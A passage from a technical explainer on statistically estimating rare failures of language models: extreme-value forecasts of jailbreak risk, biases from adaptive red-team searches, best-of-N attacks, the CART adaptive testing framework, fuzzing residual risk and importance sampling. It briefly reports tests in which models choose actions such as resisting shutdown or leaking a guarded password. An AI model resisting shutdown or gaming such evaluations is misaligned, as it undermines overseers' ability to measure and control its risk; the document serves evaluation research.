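3. Take the ten highest scores, assign the i-th highest an exceedance probability of i/(m + 1), and fit a straight line by least squares: log(exceedance probability) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to an exceedance probability of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

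Suppose a test has 1,000 queries, and the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the method, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Fitted to the test |
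| 1,000 | 0.01% | Fitted to the test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A straight line in step 3 means an exponential tail, so the method assumes that the tail index of ψ is 0. Jones and colleagues justify this partly by analogy with training language models, where loss falls as a power of computation. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is a bit like training for longer, so −log p for the riskiest query might also fall as a power of n. The analogy makes a tail index of 0 (the Gumbel type) plausible, but extreme value theory also allows the other two types.

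To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For most experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared the results with a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to −log p for all the test queries.

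The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one output per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, and 2.4 to a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the straight-line forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The average error was 0.68 lower with 1,000 test queries than with 100.

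For safety, the direction of the error matters too. The straight line underestimated the riskiest query in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the straight line tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this tendency to the exceedance probabilities in step 3. The highest of m independent scores has an exceedance probability of 1/(m + 1) on average, but the average of its logarithm is lower than log(1/(m + 1)). The fit therefore treats the top scores as more common than they typically are, and the forecast rises too fast.

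A model is usually much less likely to produce one exact sentence than a harmful answer in any wording, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment closer to real misuse. They sampled 100 or 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term for the topic. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would contain nothing riskier than the test gave an average error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was above 50% three times in four. These deployments had at most 10,000 queries, so the forecasts extrapolated less far than those for exact sentences.

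The straight line's advantage was less consistent in a test without attackers. Jones and colleagues wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the worse of two actions, such as resisting a shutdown. On single questions, the straight line's average error was 0.06 powers of ten, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When they combined ten questions into one score, the two methods were about equally accurate.

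They also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. This method identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, it identified the better model 79% of the time.

The method doesn't produce a confidence interval, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. A rough calculation suggests the intervals would be wide. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, an estimate from ten scores of how fast ψ rises with the number of queries has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example above, a rough 95% range for the riskiest query in a million would be 0.2% to 29%.

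### Forecasts from the observed distribution

Angell and colleagues forecast risk on unseen queries without assuming a tail shape. They first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, using an efficient sampling method instead of a fixed sentence. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

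They estimate F(τ) directly from the test. To check their forecasts, they took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests (7,725 in total) and split them at random, with 30% for the test and 70% for deployment. The forecasts closely matched the deployment results at several values of τ.

The random split made this a fairly easy test. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so almost every request appeared on both sides of the split, and the deployment set contained new wordings but practically no new requests. The results are weaker evidence about a deployment where people ask for things the evaluator never thought of.

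The formula also gives a forecast of zero for any τ above the highest elicitation probability in the test, however many new queries there are, because the estimated F(τ) is 1 there. Just below that maximum, the forecast depends on very few queries. If 3 of 2,300 test queries exceed τ, the forecast chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries does so is 73%, but the Clopper–Pearson interval for 3 in 2,300 gives a range of 24% to 98%. Even that range is too narrow if the three queries are paraphrases of one request.

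Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using their estimates in place of the fixed sentence in the straight-line method. This would remove the crudest part of that method's experiments, but the forecast would still depend on the straight line.

### Estimating the tail index

An evaluator could also compare models by their estimated tail index, because two models with the same mean and CVaR might still differ in how sharply severity rises among their worst outputs. Zhou tested whether this happens, using rules fixed before the main runs. A pair of models counted as an example only if they were nearly equal in mean and in CVaR at 0.9, but their tail indices differed by more than 0.10 and had confidence intervals that did not overlap. Each model also needed at least 500 scores above the threshold, an acceptable fit to the generalised Pareto distribution, and an index that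 stayed about the same when the threshold moved slightly.

Zhou ran four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the outputs with Detoxify. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to the inputs of Qwen2.5-3B seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28. The generalised Pareto distribution fitted both sets of scores well, but only 100 scores in each set were above the threshold, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the indices were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009.

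The larger runs produced another false result. The four models' indices ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean very heavy tails. An index above 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. For Mistral-Nemo, the index fell from 1.21 to −1.01 when the threshold moved from the 95th to the 99th percentile, because many of its scores were just below 1.

Zhou then applied the logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), which removes the ceiling. At the 99th percentile, the indices were between −0.18 and 0, and the distribution fitted all four models. Zhou attributes the apparent heavy tails to the ceiling, but the change of scale probably explains part of the difference. For small scores, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm, and taking the logarithm of a power-law tail always gives an exponential one. Like CVaR, the tail index depends on the severity scale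 as well as on the model.

The choice of threshold could also have produced a false finding. At the 97th percentile, the indices for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, and the comparison met every condition except stability. Qwen's index varied so much between thresholds, with a standard deviation of 0.168, that a difference of 0.139 at a single threshold is weak evidence that the models differ.

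To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ between two indices near 0, a standard test needs about

15.7 / Δ²

scores above the threshold for each model. For a difference of 0.10 this is 1,570 scores, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Zhou's own rules are stricter. In simulations with about that many scores, they detected a true difference of 0.10 only 46% of the time, and reached 80% at a difference of about 0.15.

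No pair of models met all the conditions. This is only weak evidence that tail shapes rarely differ, because only one of the six pairs was similar enough in mean and CVaR to compare, and its difference of 0.095 was just under the cutoff. There is much stronger evidence that false differences arise easily.

### Why ten scores can be enough for a forecast

Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts from ten scores, whereas Zhou needed more than a thousand to compare two tails. The main reason is that Jones and colleagues never estimate the tail index. They set it to 0 and use the ten scores only to fit a line, which takes far less data. Setting it to 0 looks reasonable given Zhou's results on the logit scale, where the indices were close to 0, although those results concern the toxicity of outputs and not the elicitation probability of queries. Zhou also needed more precision. A forecast within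 a factor of ten can be useful to a developer, but an error of 0.10 in a tail index is as large as the difference Zhou was looking for.

Fixing the index replaces random error with possible bias, and that bias grows as the extrapolation gets longer. Suppose the true index is 0.1 and σ is 1. For an event 100 times rarer than passing the threshold, an evaluator who assumes an index of 0 would forecast an excess of 4.6 when the true value is 5.8. For an event 50,000 times rarer, the forecast would be 10.8 and the true value 19.5. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running most of them. Their results therefore can't show whether the line stays straight at that scale.

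### Kinds of query that the test missed

A straight line can also fail when deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test missed. Suppose such queries make up 0.32% of traffic. A test of 44 queries has about a 13% chance of including one, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance. If the test misses them, the line describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low. Fitting the line better would not help, because the test contains no information about the missing kind.

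Schwarzer and Niekum looked for large errors on real prompts, using those marked as toxic in WildChat, the public set of conversations. They defined the elicitation probability as the chance that a response begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true figure was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend by model size. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than any experiment by Jones and colleagues, so larger tests might give better forecasts.

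Forecasts can also be too high if scores approach a ceiling, because the line keeps rising while the real scores level off. Schwarzer and Niekum found signs of this in three of four other scores they computed from WildChat, including Detoxify's toxicity score.

### Training a model so that forecasts work

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far its forecast is from the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

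Pursuing this goal alone could make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the highest chance of a leaked password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower an individual query's risk score. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

Their main language-model experiment was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. They made 0.32% of the prompts optimised attacks, so that small tests would usually miss them. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so a typical error, measured in powers of ten, shrank to roughly an eighth of its size. Training the model just to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, although it lowered the worst leak probability about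 as much as the other training did.

Forecast training had a smaller advantage for an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for higher reward reduced it by a factor of 15. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected each forecast using past errors, the factors were 52 for forecast training and 26 for ordinary training.

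Their first attempt on toxic WildChat prompts improved forecasts, but the models they checked afterwards answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A gentler version, designed to keep every risk score near its original value, left normal answers almost intact and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which makes a typical error a little over half its previous size.

A model could also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covers only the first word of the reply, so a model could leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

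The training needs a deployment-sized set of scored queries, so a developer who wants a single forecast could use those scores directly. Training makes more sense when the developer will later need many forecasts from small tests. The new passwords and grids contained the same kinds of rare danger as the training sets, so the experiments don't show that forecasts would improve for a kind of danger absent from training.

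### Changes in the queries and attackers who adapt

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, but did not study what happens when the queries change.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that overall similarity between the two distributions is not enough. Suppose two in every billion queries are of a new and very dangerous kind. These queries would barely affect standard measures of the distance between the distributions, but a deployment of a billion queries would contain about two of them, and they would be its riskiest.

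A limit on how much more common risky queries can become is more useful. If queries that score above any high threshold are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the evaluator can allow for the change by forecasting for ten times as many queries. In the earlier example, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.7% to 6.5%. This adjustment does not account for error in the fitted line.

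Any such limit is hard to justify when an attacker adapts. The simulated attackers in the misuse experiments by Jones and colleagues wrote each query without seeing the target model's answers. A real attacker can keep a promising query and vary it, which could make queries of that kind millions of times as common as in the test. Even paraphrasing requests without any feedback can have a large effect, as Angell and colleagues found.

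A red team's results can't replace the test set either. The exceedance probability of i/(m + 1) in step 3 is right on average only if the queries are independent draws from the reference distribution. If a search finds one successful prompt and tries small variations on it, the ten highest scores may all come from the same idea. Their spacing then depends on how much the searcher changed the prompt, not on how rare such prompts are among users.

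## How adaptive search breaks independent sampling

The results of an adaptive search differ from a random sample in five ways, and each causes a different error in a risk estimate. Most real searches have several of these faults at once. Looking at them separately helps because some raise the estimate and others lower it, and correcting one can leave the others in place.

### 1. The search changes the population

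Suppose users' requests fall into two families. Family A makes up 99.9% of traffic and causes a failure 0.05% of the time. Family B makes up the other 0.1% and causes a failure 30% of the time. The true failure rate is

0.999 × 0.0005 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0008.

A red team soon notices that B is more productive. If it sends 90% of its queries there, it will report

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.27,

which is about 340 times the true rate. A larger search doesn't help. With 3,000 queries, a standard 95% interval would run from about 25% to 29%, and more queries would only narrow it around the same wrong number.

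The search also yields very little information about family A, which causes about 62% of the failures that users would see. Only 300 of the 3,000 queries go to A, and there is an 86% chance that none of them produces a failure.

Reweighting can correct for the changed population if the evaluator knows how common each kind of request is among users and how likely the search was to try it. When people invent prompts as they go, the evaluator usually knows neither.

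### 2. Variants of one prompt are not independent

Suppose an evaluator draws 20 seed prompts at random from the reference distribution and writes 50 variants of each, for a total of 1,000 tests. Variants of the same seed tend to succeed or fail together. The within-seed correlation, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if two variants of one seed are no more alike than any other two prompts, and 1 if they always give the same result. With n tests in total and m variants of each seed, the number of independent tests that would give the same precision is

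n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64. The true margin of error is therefore about four times what the evaluator would calculate by treating the 1,000 tests as independent.

Writing more variants of each seed barely helps. With 500 variants per seed, the 10,000 tests give about as much information as 66 independent ones, and adding more variants can never raise this above 67. New seeds would help far more, but an adaptive search tends to concentrate on variants of whatever worked first.

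### 3. Testing stops at the first failure

Now suppose the tests are independent and the true failure rate is 0.001. A team tests until it finds a failure, then reports one divided by the number of tries. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the exact average of such reports. For a true rate of p, it is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p),

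which here is about 0.007, or seven times the true rate.

Most teams' estimates would be closer to the true rate than the average is. Half of the teams would find a failure within 693 tries, so the median estimate would be about 0.0014. The average is much higher because nearly 10% of teams would find a failure within 100 tries and report a rate of at least 0.01.

Stopping rules can also make a system look too safe. If each team gives up after 3,000 tries, about 5% of them will find nothing and report a rate of zero. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe the same reversal in studies that stop when the average passes an upper limit. The average is too high across all such studies but too low among those that never reach the limit. A confidence sequence avoids the problem because it is valid under any stopping rule.

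### 4. The worst-looking prompt is partly a product of chance

Suppose an evaluator samples 1,000 answers to each of 100 prompts, and every answer has a 0.1% chance of being a failure. The highest of the 100 observed failure rates will be about 0.42% on average. If the evaluator then samples 1,000 new answers to the prompt with the highest rate, the expected failure rate is 0.1%. Statisticians call the overestimate that comes from selecting the highest result the winner's curse.

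In practice, prompts differ in how often they produce failures, so the prompt with the most observed failures probably has a higher failure rate than average. Its true rate is still likely to be lower than the rate in the results that led the evaluator to choose it. New answers to the chosen prompt give an unbiased estimate of its failure rate.

The error has the opposite sign when a developer tests several models and releases the one with the lowest measured risk. That model probably looks safer than it is, and the developer can again check by running new tests.

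### 5. The search collects the judge's mistakes

A search that keeps the highest-scoring outputs will also keep harmless ones that the judge wrongly scored as harmful. Suppose a system never produces anything harmful, but the judge gives the top score to one random output in a thousand. A search of 3,000 outputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one false alarm. If something in the prompt caused it, such as an alarming topic, variants of that prompt will probably cause more, and false alarms might reach 2% of the search's outputs.

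The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts a measured failure rate for the judge's errors, but it would leave most of the search's false alarms in the estimate if the evaluator had measured the judge's error rates on random outputs. If the judge flagged 2% of the search's outputs and none were real failures, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on random outputs would lower the estimate only to 1.9%. The evaluator needs to measure the error rates using human labels for outputs from the search itself.

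*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an example with best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but it had the lowest after a correction that multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. This correction can make the success rate too low when the judge flags several answers to one request, since only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed.

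If the judge consistently misses one type of harm, its scores won't steer the search toward that harm, and the final estimate will leave it out.

### The effect on quantiles, CVaR and expectiles

The table gives an example of each fault for pass/fail scores at level 0.99. The arrow points from the true value to the average estimate.

| Fault | Example | Quantile | CVaR | Expectile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
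| Changed population | Two families, with 90% of queries sent to B | 0 → 1 | 0.08 → 1 | 0.07 → 0.97 |
| Dependence | One seed in 50 fails in every variant; 20 seeds with 50 variants each | 1 → 0.33 | 1 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.28 |
| Stopping at the first failure | True failure rate of 0.1% | 0 → 0.09 | 0.10 → 0.28 | 0.09 → 0.20 |
| Selection | Worst-looking of 100 equally dangerous prompts | 0 → 0 | 0.10 → 0.42 | 0.09 → 0.29 |
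| Judge errors | No real failures, 2% false alarms | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.67 |

Dependence is the only fault in the table that lowers the estimates. In this example, 67% of searches include none of the dangerous seeds, so their estimates of all three measures are zero. In the other 33%, at least 5% of tests fail, so the estimated quantile and CVaR are both 1. The estimated failure rate is still correct on average, because the high results offset the zeros. But CVaR can't exceed 1, so its high results can't fully offset the zeros, and its average estimate is too low.

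If the tests come from the right population, a CVaR estimate from a finite sample is never too high on average, and dependence between tests usually makes the underestimate worse. The quantile estimate can be too high or too low on average. For example, if only one seed in 200 were dangerous, the true quantile would be 0, but the estimate would average about 0.1.

Selection doesn't change the quantile in this example, because that would take more than ten failures in 1,000 answers and the chosen prompt typically has about four, while CVaR and the expectile rise with every extra failure.

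The changed population raises all three measures only if the search moves towards more severe outputs. If a team uses its budget on a family with frequent mild failures, it can miss a rarer, more severe kind, and all three estimates may then be too low.

### Why each family's own rate can be too low

Separate failure rates for each family, which an evaluator might report to avoid the changed population, can be biased even if every test is a random draw from its family. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that when promising options get more data, each option's average is too low in expectation.

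The theorem assumes that the number of tests is fixed in advance and that the rule for choosing the next family has two properties:

- Exploit: if the rule would choose a family given its results so far, it would still choose it if those results had a higher average and everything else were the same.
- Independence of irrelevant options: when the rule doesn't choose a family, that family's results have no effect on which other family it chooses. This condition is unnecessary when there are only two families.

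Many common search rules meet both conditions, including the greedy rule, which always tests the family with the highest average so far. The bias disappears only if a family's results don't affect how many tests it gets.

Adaptive search tends to underestimate a family's average because it runs more tests on families whose early results are high. If those results were above the family's true average, the extra tests tend to bring the measured average back down. A family whose early results were too low gets fewer tests, so its measured average often stays too low.

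In the smallest example, the evaluator tests two families once each and gives a third test to the one with the higher score. The first family wins ties. If both families fail half the time, the first family's results are:

| First two tests | Probability | Family that gets the third test | First family's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first family fails | 1/2 | First | 0.75 |
| Neither family fails | 1/4 | First | 0.25 |
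| Only the second family fails | 1/4 | Second | 0 |

The overall expected average is 0.4375, but the true failure rate is 0.5. If the two families have true failure rates a and b, Nie and colleagues give the expected errors as −½a(1 − a)b for the first family and −½b(1 − b)(1 − a) for the second.

The same three-test search on families B and A, with B first, overstates the pooled failure rate while understating both families' rates:

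| Rate | True value | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Family B | 0.3 | 0.29995 |
| Family A | 0.0005 | 0.000325 |
| All tests pooled | 0.0008 | 0.20 |

The pooled rate is about 250 times too high because B gets two of the three tests nearly every time. Family A's rate is 35% too low because A almost never gets a second test unless its first one fails. If the evaluator corrects for the changed population by weighting the two family rates by their true shares of traffic, the expected result is 0.00062, which is 22% too low.

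Shin and colleagues give a general formula for the error:

expected error = −(covariance of the family's average and its number of tests) / (expected number of tests).

If a family tends to get more tests when its average is high, the covariance between its average and its number of tests is positive, and the average is too low in expectation. Stopping early and reporting the worst-looking family both push the estimate up, so the net error can go either way. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo prove that for lil'UCB, an algorithm that samples, stops and chooses adaptively, the average of the option it reports is too high in expectation. They also criticise the title of Nie and colleagues' paper as misleading for practitioners, because its theorem covers only a fixed option, such as a single family chosen in advance, after a fixed number of tests.

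This is consistent with the original theorem because the family that looks worst varies from one search to the next, and it is often one whose results happen to be too high. Each named family's average can therefore be too low across all searches, even though the average of whichever family looks worst is too high.

Later work by Shin and colleagues extends the result from averages to the whole distribution of scores. When promising families get more tests and the total number of tests is fixed, the estimated probability of exceeding any given severity is too low on average. A family's estimated CVaR is therefore also too low on average, as is its estimated expectile when scores are pass/fail. The estimated quantile is less predictable, because with fewer than 100 tests the estimated 0.99-quantile is the highest score, and one severe output can make it far too high.

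### Correcting the bias within families

One of the two main corrections Nie and colleagues tested is data splitting, in which the evaluator runs two tests each time the search chooses a family. The search uses only the first result, and the estimate uses only the second. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of the estimate. In their simulations of 8 to 40 rounds, data splitting increased the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, by 1% to 35% compared with no correction.

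The other correction is a conditional maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses the true averages that best explain the results, given the choices the search made. In the same simulations, this removed at least 82% of the bias and reduced the mean squared error by 1% to 60%. To use it, the evaluator has to have an exact mathematical description of the selection rule and add random noise to the search's choices while it is running.

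Neither method can fix a search that has already finished. A human red team has no exact selection rule, so data splitting is the more practical choice. The second test should use a new prompt from the same family, because a second answer to the same prompt would be correlated with the first and some of the bias would remain.

These corrections also assume that each family stays the same throughout the search. Red-teamers who learn from their attempts will write better prompts as they go, so a family's early and late tests come from different populations.

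### CART and static replay

*CART* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) compared adaptive testing with static replay, which sends stored benchmark prompts to a model unchanged. In CART, a "Challenger" model writes a test, the target model responds and a "Judge" model scores the response. The Challenger can build on stored prompts and earlier results.

CART begins by testing each of 12 risk categories. It then often uses Thompson sampling to choose the next category. For each category, with f failures in n tests, it draws a random number from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, then tests the category with the highest number. Categories with many failures tend to get high numbers, but those with few tests can still be chosen because their numbers vary more.

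One experiment tested Kimi K2.6 with all 49 pairings of seven models as Challenger and Judge. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0% under adaptive testing and from 0% to 5.5% under static replay. In a separate experiment based on 760 cases from three benchmarks of harmful requests, adaptive testing raised GLM-5.2's failure rate by 15.07 percentage points. Failures in these experiments include hallucination and refusing safe requests, as well as harmful compliance.

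Zhang and colleagues state that their results show what the tests discovered, "not how often failures occur in real deployments". In one 99-round run, for example, the initial scan of 12 tests found no failures, but after a failure in round 13, the search began to concentrate on its most productive categories. Two categories received 58 of the remaining 87 tests, or 67%.

The failure rate also depended heavily on the Judge. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, it was 27.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 was the Judge and 77.0% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was. Strictness alone may not explain the gap, because each Judge's scores also steered the search in a different direction. In an audit of another run, where Kimi was the Judge, six models agreed with its pass/fail decisions 98.9% of the time, but this doesn't show whether Claude or Gemini judged more accurately.

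CART rewrites prompts and learns from earlier results, while static replay does neither, so comparing them doesn't isolate the benefit of learning. A third version that rewrote prompts without seeing any results would separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured what each component contributes, and they don't report confidence intervals.

They report that the failure rates settled as testing continued. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, none of the seven cumulative rates varied by more than 1.5 percentage points between 225 and 285 tests. This is weak evidence that the rates are accurate, because the search of families A and B would also settle, at 0.27. Cumulative rates also change slowly, so the failure rate in the last 60 tests could have been seven points higher than in the first 225 and moved the cumulative rate by only 1.5 points.

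The theorem about downward bias doesn't apply directly to CART's category rates. This kind of Thompson sampling meets the theorem's conditions, but the Challenger uses earlier results to write new tests, so a category's tests don't all come from one fixed population. CART provides much better evidence that adaptive testing finds failures than of how common those failures are.

### Undiscovered failures in software testing

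Software testers face a similar problem with fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs to look for bugs in other software. When a fuzzer has found no bugs, testers want to know how likely the next input is to reveal one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. In fuzzing, a "species" is a distinct program behaviour, such as a path through the code.

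The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal a new behaviour is

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once. To see why this works, suppose each test shows one behaviour and the tester removes a test at random. The chance that its behaviour appears in none of the other tests is exactly f₁ / n. If the next test comes from the same distribution, its chance of showing something new should be about the same.

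For example, if 3,000 tests include 12 behaviours that appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next test reveals a new behaviour is 0.4%. If none of the tests revealed a bug, any bug would be a new behaviour, so 0.4% is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next test reveals a bug. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using this limit to decide when testing can stop. Unlike the rule of three, the estimate has no margin for sampling error, so it would be zero if no behaviour appeared exactly once.

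The method assumes that the next test resembles the earlier ones, but greybox fuzzers are designed to improve as they run. They save and vary inputs that reach new parts of the code, so the chance of reaching a particular bug can rise during testing. In a preliminary study of six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, Böhme initially found that the estimates still worked reasonably well.

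In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially and systematically underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing. They call this adaptive bias. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to that level.

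Adaptive bias makes the risk look too low, whereas the search of families A and B made it look far too high, because the two estimates are meant to predict different things. The two-family example uses a search to estimate the risk from ordinary users, who send dangerous requests less often than the search does. The fuzzing estimate uses a search's past results to predict its next test, which may be more effective than the earlier ones. Similarly, if a red team has failed 3,000 times but has just found a promising approach, those failures may be of little use in predicting whether its next attempt will succeed.

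Corrections for adaptive bias are still inaccurate. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested three estimators designed for greybox fuzzing on eight programs. One gave estimates at least 100 times too low for every program. The other two typically gave estimates about 33 and 71 times too high.

The more accurate of these two also accounts for tests that reveal many new behaviours at once. In Lee and Böhme's illustrative example, the hundredth test reaches a long, unexplored section of code, and the number of behaviours seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The usual formula divides that number by the 100 tests and gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their method instead counts the tests that contain at least one such behaviour, and there are three, so the estimate is 0.03. The same adjustment would matter for a red team if a single jailbreak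 produced many new kinds of harmful output.

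## Reweighting search results with known probabilities

An evaluator who knows the probabilities behind a search can correct for the changed population by weighting each result. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

### The estimator

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the reference distribution, and q(x) its probability under the sampling method, known as the proposal distribution. The importance weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). Let h(x) be 1 if the input causes a failure and 0 otherwise. After n draws from q, the estimated failure rate is

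(1/n) × [w(x₁)h(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)h(xₙ)].

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated searches is the true rate. The proof takes two lines:

average of w(x)h(x) under q = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

= Σ p(x)h(x) = true failure rate.

The cancellation works only under the support condition, which requires q(x) to be above zero for every input that users might send and that can cause a failure.

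The ideal proposal would draw only failures, each in proportion to how common it is among users. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the answer, but it shows what a good one should approximate.

### Weighted quantiles, CVaR and expectiles

To estimate an exceedance probability, the evaluator sets h(x) to 1 whenever the severity is above a given level. Suppose a tester has a sampler for the running example that produces each of the four severity levels a quarter of the time, and that all outputs of the same severity have the same weight. A sample of 1,000 might look like this:

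| Severity | Draws | Weight | Weighted share | Weighted exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 3.92 | 0.9408 | 0.0205 |
| 0.2 | 260 | 0.06 | 0.0156 | 0.0049 |
| 0.6 | 245 | 0.016 | 0.0039 | 0.0010 |
| 1.0 | 255 | 0.004 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The weighted shares add up to 0.961 instead of 1 because the sample happened to contain slightly too few harmless outputs. The tester can assign the missing 0.039 to severity 0, which leaves the exceedance probabilities unchanged. The weighted distribution function is then 1 minus the exceedance probability. The tester can instead divide every share by the total, which adds a small bias but is necessary when the tester knows the weights only up to a constant.

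The tail measures follow from the weighted distribution in the usual way. The 0.99-quantile is 0.2, and CVaR at 0.99 is

(0.00102 × 1.0 + 0.00392 × 0.6 + 0.00506 × 0.2) / 0.01 = 0.438.

The expectile, calculated from the same balance condition as before but with weighted averages, is 0.227. The true values are 0.2, 0.44 and 0.228. For any other distortion risk measure, the tester applies its distortion function g to the weighted exceedance probabilities.

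The standard error of this CVaR estimate is about 0.008, compared with 0.113 for 1,000 independent outputs. A tester would need roughly 180,000 independent outputs to match that precision. Real samplers are rarely this good, because building such a good one requires knowing in advance where the severe outputs are.

### The two families, reweighted

In the earlier example of two families of requests, A makes up 99.9% of traffic and fails 0.05% of the time, and B makes up the rest and fails 30% of the time. If a team sends 100 queries to A and 900 to B, each A query has a weight of 0.999/0.1 = 9.99, and each B query has a weight of 0.001/0.9 = 0.0011. On average, B's 270 failures add 0.0003 to the estimate, and A's 0.05 failures add 0.0005. The total is the true failure rate, 0.0008.

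The estimator is correct on average, but no single run gives an estimate close to the true rate. Runs average 0.05 failures in A, but about 95% of them have none and give an estimate of about 0.0003. Nearly all the others have exactly one, which raises the estimate to about 0.0103, or 13 times the true rate.

The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem. In a run with no failures in A, the 95% interval is about 0.027% to 0.033%, because A's identical results appear to have no sampling error. It is safer to compute a Clopper–Pearson upper limit for each family, allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each. The combined upper limit is then about 3.7%, which is valid but 46 times the true rate.

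A random sample of 1,000 queries would typically contain one failure or none, but its estimate would have a standard error of 0.0009, compared with 0.0022 for the reweighted search. Sending about 980 of the 1,000 queries to A would give the most precise estimate. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that finding more failures doesn't necessarily improve an estimate of how common they are.

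If the team sends every query to B, the search violates the support condition. Every run then gives an estimate of about 0.0003, and no weighting can recover the failures in A.

### Checking and limiting the weights

A common check on the weights is the effective sample size,

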